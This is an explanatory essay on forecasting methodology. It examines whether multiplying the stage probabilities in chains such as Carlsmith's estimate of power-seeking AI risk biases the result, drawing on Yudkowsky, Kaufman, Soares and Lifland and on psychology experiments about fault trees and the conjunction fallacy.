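Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes sound, but did not think stating the conditions was enough. His best evidence is the list of reasons Bentham's Bulldog gave for optimism about more sophisticated methods. Two of them are that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, which rewards wanted behaviour during training, and that they can train it in many environments. But the stage covering these methods only matters if ordinary training, which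 already includes reinforcement learning, has failed to make AI safe. Harms called this double counting, since the same evidence raises the chance of safety at two stages.

Harms misread the stage about ordinary training as covering only reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people's ratings of an AI's answers guide its training. A commenter on his essay, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, argued that the blogger meant it as shorthand for the usual methods in general. Harms accepted that he had missed this and that much of his attack on the 70% might fail. On the broader reading, the charge of double counting still holds and is if anything stronger, because the next stage then starts from the assumption that all the usual methods have failed.

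Small corrections can change the total considerably. If the failure of ordinary training should lower the 70% for better methods to 50%, and the failure of those methods should lower the 60% for a shutdown to 50%, the total roughly doubles, from 2.6% to 5.4%. A correction could also lower the total. Obviously misaligned AI might scare people into shutting it down, which would be a reason to raise the 60%.

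Harms also objected to falling back on general uncertainty at each stage instead of imagining the situation it describes. His example was a year-by-year estimate of humanity's chance of surviving a century with superintelligent AI. A 99% chance of survival might seem reasonable for a distant year like 2093, but a hundred such guesses multiply to 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Because the stages in this chain are years of survival, setting their probabilities too low makes the risk look too high, whereas the same error in a chain of steps toward catastrophe makes it look too low.

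Harms used a similar chain himself to argue against the 60% chance of a shutdown. He pointed out that the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban it more or less permanently. Five steps at 80% each give only about a one in three chance. But his own complaint applies to those 80% figures, because people who have just united to defeat a dangerous AI would presumably be much keener than usual to ban it. Even replacing 60% with one in three only raises the total to 4.4%.

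He suggested using just two stages, whether anyone builds superintelligence and whether things go well if they do. That makes it harder to count the same evidence twice, but it hides what the second judgment depends on. The dispute provides no gap to measure because Bentham's Bulldog took the product as his overall estimate. Harms thought that Bentham's Bulldog, by his own standards, should have been closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%.

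### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Suppose the right probability of some event is 90%, and someone divides it into 24 stages. If they give each stage 95%, which sounds confident, the product is 29%. For the product to be 90%, each stage would need a probability of about 99.6%.

Few people would be comfortable giving 99.6% to 24 claims in a row. Yudkowsky thought people who have read about overconfidence would be especially reluctant to give high probabilities, since they have learned that events they call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. He said the 90% and 80% for Trump's last two stages would have sounded overconfident without a betting market to back them up. He added that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

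Being cautious about each stage leads to a very confident conclusion. One reader of Carlsmith's draft complained in a comment that a 5% chance of catastrophe is a 95% chance of no catastrophe, which is just as bold as the reverse. The reader also suspected that some people lower their estimates of AI risk to avoid looking like crackpots. This different sort of caution need not produce a gap between the chained product and the holistic estimate, because a person worried about sounding alarmist has the same reason to lower both.

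Reluctance to sound overconfident lowers the product even when the stages are independent or each is perfectly conditioned on the earlier ones. The resulting gap should grow with the number of stages and come mainly from stages that really are very likely. But if people shift all their estimates towards 50%, they will also overstate the unlikely stages. For example, if the right probabilities for two stages are 5% and 90%, and someone moves each a tenth of the way towards 50%, the estimates become 9.5% and 86%, and their product is 8.2% instead of 4.5%. Shifting estimates towards 50% therefore makes a chained product too low only when most of the stages are likely, or when there are many of them.

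A dislike of sounding certain can explain only a limited part of any underestimate in Carlsmith's case. His two highest figures were 80% for strong incentives to build the systems and 95% for the loss of human power being a catastrophe. If he had given 95% and 99%, the product would have risen from 5.1% to only 6.4%. To get above 10%, he would have had to raise some of his other four figures, which were between 40% and 65%. Those may well have been too low, but a dislike of sounding certain is a less natural explanation for them.

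Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version of his argument partly to check whether the number of premises was lowering his answer. It gave 4.55%, close to the 5.14% from his original six premises. This check would have been informative if he had estimated the three probabilities afresh. Suppose caution had lowered each of his six original probabilities to 90% of its proper value. Their product would then have been 53% of its proper value, while the same caution would have left a three-stage product at 73%. The three-premise version should therefore have given about 7%.

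The individual estimates support the same conclusion. The last three stages of the long version multiply to about 25%, and he gave the single premise that replaced them 20%. If he had been understating each separate stage, he should have given the merged premise more than 25%. The comparison isn't exact, because the short version drops the assumption of strong incentives, but that seems unlikely to hide a large effect.

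Carlsmith put little weight on the check. He was trying to keep the versions consistent, so he would probably have treated a result of 7% as something to fix. He suggested that a much longer version might also be valuable because it could reveal steps hidden inside the six premises, but he didn't write one.

### Kaufman's defence of chains

Yudkowsky's second example, after Silver, was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman listed many things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each one. Yudkowsky called the result "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

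Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), replied that his probabilities had been conditional, as a footnote to the original post explained. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for instance, assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also tried to imagine what success at the early stages would mean. He thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would cost too much, because a future that had got that far would almost certainly have cheap, powerful computers. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for a low answer, and he had decided before doing the calculation how high the result would have to be for him to sign up.

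Kaufman conceded that his first version included so many "other" ways to fail that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later reduced them. He also agreed that it is very hard to take in a long series of imagined successes, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained the difficulty. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that everything involved in freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would make it more likely that somebody develops the technology for revival. With about 30 probabilities in the chain, nobody can think through every such explanation and adjust each figure to match.

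Kaufman still thought chains were useful. Going through the steps makes people notice what could go wrong, which helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had given only two cases of the method failing, and he asked readers for more. Two hand-picked cases can't show that a method usually fails, and one of these isn't yet a known failure, because nobody knows whether cryonics will work.

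Kaufman's own example of multiplying probabilities successfully was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to predict how many people will become customers. They estimate what fraction of people get through each step and multiply the fractions. Kaufman said that this works fairly well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly. But a business can measure how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next, so its fractions are already conditional probabilities and nobody has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. There are no such cases to count for Carlsmith's fifth stage.

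Forecasters offer a closer comparison. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used chains all the time. Another forecaster, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, had used chains of up to four steps and thought they helped because people overreact to dramatic first steps. After a border clash, for example, people may overestimate the chance of war until they ask what else would have to happen. On this account, the gap appears because the chain corrects a holistic estimate that is too high, whereas Yudkowsky would blame the chain for the same gap. Both comments are recollections, not measurements, and four steps about next year's politics are easier to judge than six about AI by 2070.

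Nobody in this dispute has found a flaw in the chain rule. It is a theorem, so correct conditional probabilities multiply to the correct probability of the chain event, however many stages there are. Yudkowsky's objections to the figures people put into it are good reasons to check those figures, but they don't justify his advice never to use the method. Someone who judges the whole outcome at once still has to allow for how the steps depend on one another, and their mistakes are harder to find because they don't write the steps down.

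When readers raised the multiple-stage fallacy, Carlsmith replied that he doubted it was the real source of disagreement. He expected few people who rejected his 5% to accept his six probabilities and object only to multiplying them. The reader who had complained about the 5% seems to fit this expectation. That reader put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 95%, assuming that the first AI able to match top scientists in two unrelated hard sciences is about as opaque as the language models of 2020 and that the world order has not been upended before then. Someone with that view would reject several of Carlsmith's stage probabilities, however he combined them.

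## Routes to catastrophe that the chain leaves out

Someone can accept all six of Carlsmith's probabilities, agree that they multiply to about 5%, and coherently put the overall risk at 9%. They only have to think there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe in which at least one of the six premises is false. A path like that is an omitted route, a way to the catastrophe that does not pass through every stage of the chain. The identity for the catastrophe event then gives:

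P(catastrophe) = P(chain event) + P(catastrophe without the full chain) = 5% + 4% = 9%

The person therefore expects a catastrophe in 4 of every 95 futures where the chain breaks, or about 4.2%. Their holistic estimate is nearly double the product, even though every stage probability may be right. Raising the stage probabilities until their product reached 9% would close the gap but overstate the chance that all six premises are true.

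### What a chain can leave out

Some omitted routes lead to catastrophe even though one of the chain's premises is false. Carlsmith's second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build the dangerous systems, but scientists might build them out of curiosity. His third is that such systems will look attractive enough to deploy, but somebody might deploy an unattractive one by accident. Carlsmith also allowed that AI might seek power without having all the abilities in his first premise. These routes all end in the catastrophe he was estimating, so any holistic estimate of it should include them.

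Other omitted routes lead to AI catastrophes in which people don't lose control of power-seeking AI. For example, a small group might use perfectly obedient AI to take permanent control of a country or the world. These routes count only if the holistic estimate covers AI catastrophes in general.

The chain also leaves out routes that nobody has thought of. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, reviewed Carlsmith's draft in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares thought some catastrophes would fall outside the premises. When Carlsmith asked which, Soares mentioned accidental deployment and a general category of weird and surprising violations of Carlsmith's conditions. Forecasters can't examine the routes in that category one by one, so any probability they give it is a guess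 about how much they tend to miss.

Surprises can also save people, and most of Soares's hope for the future rests on something he hasn't thought of. But a careful forecaster has already allowed for surprises that prevent the catastrophe, because they make some stage in the chain less likely. The product omits surprises that cause a catastrophe by another route.

### How much Carlsmith and Lifland allowed

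Carlsmith described his estimates as "lower bounds" for this reason, though he added only a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes outside the premises. In his replies to Soares, he argued that nearly any story in which power-seeking AI ruins humanity's future includes a trillion dollars of damage, the loss of human power, and that loss being a catastrophe. He also thought his first premise was easy to meet. In his view, the main scenarios left out were ones where the incentives are weak, or where safe AI is easy to build and people mess up anyway. He thought these made up far less than half of the risk.

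His stage probabilities imply that the advanced systems become feasible but the second or third premise fails in about 44% of futures (13% and 31%). If the extra one or two points of risk all come from those futures, the chance of catastrophe in them is between about 2% and 5%, compared with about 25% in futures where the first three premises hold. That fits his remark that he would feel a lot less worried if he learned that one of the premises was false.

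The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report in 2022, gave higher probabilities for four of the six stages:

65% × 90% × 75% × 90% × 80% × 95% = 30%

Lifland's product was 30%, and he predicted 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI, whether or not it satisfied the six premises. He therefore added five to ten percentage points, while Carlsmith added one or two to a product of 5%, but Lifland was answering a broader question and started from a much higher product. The two allowances are similar as fractions of the product. Lifland's was between a sixth and a third, and Carlsmith's was between a fifth and two fifths.

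Lifland's figures imply a 7% to 14% chance of an AI catastrophe in the futures where the chain fails. That range seems plausible for someone who takes misuse seriously, so his figures aren't evidence that he underestimated the stages or overestimated the total.

### Whether survival is what needs many things to go right

Soares had a more basic objection. He thought Carlsmith's chain got the problem backwards, because in it humanity avoids catastrophe unless every event in a series happens.

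Suppose someone is unsure about everything and gives each of six stages to catastrophe a 50% chance. They get a 1.6% chance of catastrophe. If they had listed six requirements for survival instead, the same uncertainty would have given them a 1.6% chance of survival. Soares feared that Carlsmith's answer came largely from the choice to list requirements for catastrophe rather than survival. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the 1.6% that six stages at 50% give and the 12.5% that three give.

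Carlsmith had also worded his argument in terms of humanity being fine, but this didn't satisfy Soares. In that version any one piece of good luck is still enough, so it is the same calculation with the labels changed. Soares wanted to see a chain in which survival itself has several requirements:

| Requirement for surviving to 2070 | Illustrative probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 years to prepare | 50% | 50% |
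| Alignment turns out to be technically pretty easy | 75% | 37.5% |
| Researchers take alignment seriously and handle it competently | 60% | 22.5% |

These were not Soares's own probabilities. They show how someone trying to sound reasonable at each step can arrive at a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He thought a forecaster should write down both kinds of chain and then try to reconcile them.

Carlsmith found this helpful, but doubted that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. So this chain also leaves out routes, in this case routes to survival. If the chance of surviving with at least one requirement missing is 30%, the overall chance of survival is 22.5% + 30% × 77.5%, or about 46%, which is about twice the product.

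Treating a chained product as the full probability of an outcome counts every omitted route to that outcome as if it led to the opposite one. This understates the probability of catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain and of survival in Soares's. If Carlsmith's premises are enough for catastrophe and Soares's requirements are enough for survival, a person could accept both sets of numbers and consistently put the risk anywhere from 5% to 77.5%.

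Carlsmith also argued that some outcomes do need many things to happen. His example was being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought AI catastrophe had at least two separate parts (the AI gets built, and everyone dies as a result) and probably three. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but thought survival was the outcome with the long list of requirements. They disagree about what happens if nobody does anything unusually well. If advanced AI is dangerous by default, survival needs a special explanation, and if it is mostly safe by default, catastrophe does. Rearranging the stages can make this disagreement easier to see, but can't settle it.

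Lifland explained a similar worry by analogy to strategy board games. Good players often aim for a position from which they will probably win, rather than just trying not to lose on the next turn. For AI, such a position would be one in which nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. For example, the main developers might agree to slow down and use less dangerous AI to watch for anyone who doesn't.

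He suspected that people who ask only how a catastrophe might happen picture one system and forget how many developers there will be. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that takes over, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If either all of them would make the same mistake or none would, the chance stays at 5%. But Carlsmith's fourth stage already covers any deployed system, so a reader who pictures only one has set that stage's probability too low. Correcting this raises the product, whereas adding an omitted route would not.

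Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a near-ideal future depends on much more than power-seeking AI, including misuse, other extinction risks and mediocrity. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still thought it worth asking which states of the world would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe, even if far from ideal.

### How a list of routes can inflate the total

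Listing more routes is a risky remedy, because a long list can make the total too high just as a long chain can make a product too low. Suppose the 4% for omitted routes is correct and consists of ten separate routes at 0.4% each. A forecaster who thinks that anything under 1% sounds overconfident gives each route 1%. The omitted routes then add up to 10%, and the total is 15% instead of 9%. If the forecaster divides the same 4% into 40 routes and still gives each 1%, the total reaches 45%.

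Adding the probabilities of different routes can also count some futures twice. This happens if some futures contain both a coup carried out with AI and a disastrous war fought with it. It also happens if a supposedly different route turns out to contain all six of Carlsmith's premises, since the product already includes it. A person can make these mistakes without writing any numbers down, just by reflecting that there are so many ways for things to go wrong. Their holistic estimate would then be too high, and the gap would look just like one caused by routes the chain really does omit.

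### Missing branches in fault trees

Psychologists have found evidence that people allow too little for what a list omits. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this using a fault tree for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can fail into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives more details of the experiments.

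One group of college students saw a tree with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a branch for all other problems. Two more groups saw trees missing three of the six named branches. The instructions warned everybody that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The researchers later repeated the task with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

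Students who saw a shorter tree should have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The last column below shows what that total would have been, based on the answers of the group that saw the full tree.

| Group | Branches missing | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had fully allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
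| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share in one case and 28% in the other, while the mechanics moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues called the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, but the mechanics still missed more than half of the share. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

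The comparison figures are other people's guesses, not repair records, so the experiments show that answers depend on the diagram but not whether people who saw the full tree answered accurately. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches. This supports the worry about long lists of routes, because dividing up a danger can make it seem larger.

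All the stages of a chain must happen, whereas any branch of a fault tree is enough for failure. But Carlsmith's whole chain is like one branch of a larger tree of AI catastrophes, and a reader who has just worked through it has seen that branch in great detail and the others hardly at all. If the reader then adds something for omitted routes, the amount will probably be too small. At the mechanics' rate, a correct 4% would come out as about 1.6%, which is within the one or two points Carlsmith allowed. We can't confidently apply a rate from car trouble to AI catastrophe, and Carlsmith had at least thought about specific routes he'd left out, but the comparison suggests that his allowance could easily be too low.

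The holistic estimate may be too low for the same reason. In a second experiment, people who saw a shorter tree judged starting failures from all causes less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Someone who estimates the overall risk of AI just after reading a chain might likewise neglect the routes outside it. The gap would then be small because both figures leave out the same routes. Someone who hasn't read a chain can also miss routes, since they rely on whichever ones come to mind.

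Warning readers that the chain is incomplete may not help much. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested whether the "all other" figures are low because people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the diagram to include everything important. The results pointed mainly to the failure to think of causes, with ambiguous branches making it worse, and did not support the trust explanation. If the same holds for AI risk, describing a few concrete routes should help more than repeating that the product is a lower bound, although a long list could inflate the estimate.

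### How much omitted risk a gap requires

If the stage probabilities are right and the holistic estimate is for the catastrophe event, simple subtraction shows how much the omitted routes must contribute. Dividing that amount by the chance that the chain fails shows how dangerous the remaining futures have to be. For a chained product of 5%:

| Holistic estimate | Needed from omitted routes | Share of the total risk | Chance of catastrophe if the chain fails |
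|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1 point | 17% | 1.1% |
| 7% | 2 points | 29% | 2.1% |
| 9% | 4 points | 44% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 5 points | 50% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 15 points | 75% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 45 points | 90% | 47.4% |

Carlsmith's own allowance for omitted routes covers the first two rows. If omitted routes alone explained his revised figure of more than 10%, they would make up over half of the risk, which he had told Soares he didn't believe. Unless he changed his mind, they explain at most part of his revision. In the same exchange, he said he had been thinking of revising his fifth stage because a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely linked to humanity losing power than he had assumed. He gave no new number, but raising that stage from 40% to 60% would increase the product to 7.7%, and adding two percentage points for omitted routes would bring the total to nearly 10%.

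A broader definition of catastrophe makes larger allowances for omitted routes believable. In the paper on catastrophes other than loss of control, for instance, those catastrophes account for half of the 12% estimate. By Carlsmith's figures, though, the advanced systems never become feasible in 35% of futures. If AI poses little danger in those, a total of 20% requires about a 25% chance of catastrophe in the other futures where the chain fails, even under a broad definition. Carlsmith gave about the same risk to futures where the first three premises hold, so a person who estimates 20% would need to consider misuse or some other separate danger about as serious as misaligned AI in its most worrying circumstances.

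For the total to reach 50%, the chance of catastrophe in those remaining futures would have to be about 75%. Hardly anyone who thinks AI is that dangerous would accept Carlsmith's stage probabilities. Soares didn't, and his own probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77% before he adds anything for omitted routes.

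## How the conjunction fallacy can produce a gap in either direction

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts. It can put a holistic estimate above or below the chained product, depending on whether the person is judging the chain event or the catastrophe event. People usually cite it against holistic estimates that are higher than the product.

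In the best-known example, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 142 students read a description of a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first.

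Tversky and Kahneman thought the students were judging how well each statement fitted Linda. Expertise did little to prevent the conjunction fallacy, which practising physicians committed in 91% of comparisons when they ranked a patient's likely symptoms. Training in statistics helped when people saw both statements together, and only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. But when each person saw only one of the two statements, the trained groups did no better than the untrained ones. Someone who gives a single holistic estimate of AI risk is usually in the same position, because they don't have a narrower or broader version of the question in front of them.

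### Overestimating the chain event

If people overestimate the probability of combinations of events, a holistic estimate of the chain event will be higher than the product even when every stage probability is right. Decomposition underestimation also makes the holistic estimate higher than the product, but in that case the product is too low.

To see which figure is wrong, we need a case with a known answer. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) describes one that used boxes of marbles. Five boxes on a computer screen each contained a fixed proportion of solid-coloured marbles, from 20% to 95%, and the rest were striped. The 29 students watched the computer draw 40 marbles from each box, then estimated the probability of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing a particular kind from each of two boxes. More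 accurate answers gave them a better chance of a cash bonus.

The students overestimated the probabilities of single draws by 3 to 4 percentage points on average and those of pairs by 17 to 18. The errors on single draws are too small to explain the errors on pairs. If the right probability of each draw is 50% and a student says 53.5%, the product is 28.6% instead of 25%, which is less than 4 points too high. After watching another 40 marbles from each box, the students were better at ranking the pairs by likelihood, but still overestimated their probabilities by about as much as before.

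Nilsson and colleagues proposed that many people average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the lower one. With the weight of 80% that they used, probabilities of 50% and 80% give:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

The right answer for two independent draws is 50% × 80% = 40%. Anyone who averages two different probabilities instead commits the conjunction fallacy, because the average is always higher than the lower probability. Of the 19 students whose first-round answers were consistent enough to analyse, 14 gave answers that averaging described better than multiplication did.

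In a second experiment, with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for the single draws on the computer while they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average, compared with 20 points for those who had to remember their estimates. But by the last round, 6 of the 20 students who could see their estimates were making conjunction errors on more than nine tenths of the pairs, while 8 were making them on fewer than a tenth. A person who has just written down six stage probabilities can also see their own estimates, so their holistic estimate of the chain event should be less inflated than one made without them.

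Using marbles also avoids a problem with earlier experiments. In 1976 the psychologist Robert Wyer found that people's estimates of the probability that a person had two attributes were systematically higher than the product of their estimates for each. But a person's attributes are often related, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give too low an answer, as it did for the two-headed coin. Draws from separate boxes are independent, so the product is correct and the direct estimates are too high.

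### From two marbles to six stages

The marble experiments show the direction of the error, but not how large it would be for a six-stage chain with a probability of around 5%. Nilsson and colleagues tested only pairs of independent events. They argued that people probably combine related events in the same way, because between 40% and 60% of answers in other experiments contained conjunction errors whether or not the events were related. That is a reason to expect the error in AI forecasts too.

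Averaging alone can't explain the holistic estimates that careful forecasters give. The lowest of Carlsmith's six stage probabilities is 40%, so any weighted average of them is at least 40%. He gave "more than 10%", so if he was averaging at all, something else was keeping his estimate down. But a much weaker tendency toward the average could still double an estimate from 5% to 10%.

If people do partly average, the gap should grow with the number of stages. For two stages at 50% each, the average is 50% and the product is 25%, so the average is twice as high. For six stages at 50% each, the average is still 50% but the product is 1.6%, so the average is 32 times as high. Reluctance to give high probabilities also makes the gap grow with the number of stages, so a larger gap for longer chains would not show which figure was wrong.

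A second mechanism may matter more for a long, well-argued report. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* attributes conjunction errors partly to averaging and partly to how strongly the available evidence supports the added event. For example, Linda's student politics make it believable that she is a feminist, even though they are no evidence that she is a bank teller. A report that argues for each of six premises gives readers some evidence for every one, so they could find the whole story convincing without allowing for how many parts of it have to be true.

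Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1976 paper by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein for the claim that a detailed scenario can seem more probable than just some of its events. They also cite work by Maya Bar-Hillel for the claim that people who judge by imagining scenarios favour an outcome that requires a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. Carlsmith's chain is a series of fairly likely steps, while the routes it omits are many and individually unlikely. A person could therefore overestimate the chain and underestimate everything outside it, and the two errors would partly cancel in their estimate of the overall risk.

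Yudkowsky has warned about both the conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy. *Burdensome Details* applies the conjunction fallacy to futurists, whose detailed histories of the future can sound plausible even though every added detail makes them less probable. The two warnings are compatible because the conjunction fallacy is about judging a story as a whole, while the multiple-stage fallacy is about multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

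### When the chain seems likelier than the catastrophe

People who estimate the probability of catastrophe directly may not have a specific scenario in mind. A detailed account of how AI could disempower humanity might then seem more likely than a bare statement that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, even though the statement covers that account and every other route. This can make the holistic estimate lower than the product.

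Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern in July 1982 among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also asked forecasters about oil and 245 students about floods. Different people judged the two versions of each question.

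| Outcome in 1983 | Average estimate for the outcome alone | Added cause | Average estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

These are geometric means, which suit small probabilities because one very high answer affects them less. The forecasters gave the diplomatic break more than three times the probability when it was paired with an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be after an invasion than to judge how likely both are together. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

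The result doesn't show which group was more accurate. Suppose the right probability of an invasion was 1%, and an invasion would have led to a break half the time. The probability of both was then 0.5%, so the group that considered the invasion was about right, and the other group's holistic estimate of 0.14% was much too low. Multiplying would have corrected it. If the right probability of an invasion was only 0.1%, the probability of both was 0.05%, and the estimate from the group that considered the invasion was about nine times too high.

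None of these forecasters had to multiply probabilities. For the same effect to make a chained product too high, the details would have to raise the individual stage probabilities. For example, someone might read several pages about how deployed AI could seek power and then overestimate the probability of that stage. If the details don't affect the stage probabilities, the product may be accurate and the holistic estimate too low because the forecaster, given only the bare question, didn't think of a route to catastrophe.

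### Support theory

Support theory explains how the wording of a question could have this effect. Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, proposed it in 1994. In this theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person thinks of for it. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is A's share of the total support:

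judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose A can happen in two separate ways, A₁ and A₂. Naming them usually brings more evidence to mind than the bare description does, and judging them separately can bring more still:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

For example, a person might assign "an AI catastrophe" a support of 3 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 97, which gives a judged probability of 3%. The person then considers three kinds of AI catastrophe separately: power-seeking AI, deliberate misuse and everything else. If these have supports of 5, 2 and 1, the total for catastrophe is 8. With the alternative still at 97, the judged probability rises to 8/105, or 7.6%, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

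In this example, power-seeking AI on its own would get 5/102, or 4.9%, which is higher than the 3% for AI catastrophes of every kind. The inequalities allow this because they compare the bare description with all its parts together, not with each part separately.

In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, just mentioning feminism made a statement about Linda seem more likely. Three groups each rated the likelihood of one statement on a scale from 1 to 9. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3. The same statement with a note that she might or might not be a feminist averaged 3.9, although it describes the same event. The statement that she is a feminist bank teller averaged 4.5.

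Support theory also fits the experiments with fault trees, where people who saw more branches gave higher estimates of the chance that a car wouldn't start. The theory doesn't imply that the higher estimate is more accurate. A fuller description can remind people of real dangers, but it can also make them count weak evidence several times.

### Two wordings of a question about extinction

The research group AI Impacts has tested for this effect by asking machine learning researchers about extinction in two ways. Some researchers gave the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Others gave the probability that humans will fail to control advanced AI systems and that this failure will cause the same outcome. The second question describes a narrower event, so the probability should be no higher. The 2022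 medians below come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and the other figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey and includes 2022 results for comparison.

| Year | Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI advances | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | Failure to control AI | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
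| 2023 | AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | Failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

In both years, the median was twice as high for the narrower question. But no respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The survey software assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

In its account of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that the difference might come from random variation between the groups or from people's tendency to judge probability by how well a description fits their picture of something, as with Linda. Random variation is plausible for 2022, when the means differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7. It is much less plausible for 2023, when the means differed by only 3.2 points but the larger number of respondents reduced the standard error to about 1.2. Chance alone would produce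 a difference that large in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. Katja Grace, who led the survey, noted in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the median was close to the dividing line between them. In 2023, only 51.4% of those who answered the question about control gave 10% or more, just enough to make the median 10%. The median for that question was double the median for the broader one, but the mean was only about 1.2 times as large.

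The 2023 survey also asked a third version of the question, about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years. This version is also narrower than the first, but its mean was slightly lower, as it should be, at 14.4%, and its median was 5%. Losing control of AI suggests how a disaster might happen, while a deadline doesn't. This fits the results for Poland and oil, where the added detail was a possible cause.

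Some researchers may also have misread the question about control, which asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction". A hurried reader could take this to mean the chance of extinction if humans can't control AI, which should be higher. The surveys so far are modest evidence that naming a cause raises estimates of AI risk, but they didn't ask anyone to multiply stages. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a further survey in 2024, whose results weren't out when Grace wrote it.

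### Objections to the fallacy

Many psychologists have argued that people who choose the feminist bank teller aren't making a mistake about probability. They may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist, because the other statement mentions feminism. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the shorter statement, and 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies* (Lu, 2015) describes a later experiment by Moro that listed "a bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, and errors were still common.

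Another possible explanation is that people read "and" as "or". Lu found that some participants misread the combined statement, so this probably explains some of the errors. It is a poor explanation for the errors with the marbles, because the instructions told students that they were judging one combined outcome, and they could earn more by being accurate. The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version, so the contrast with a second statement can't have misled them.

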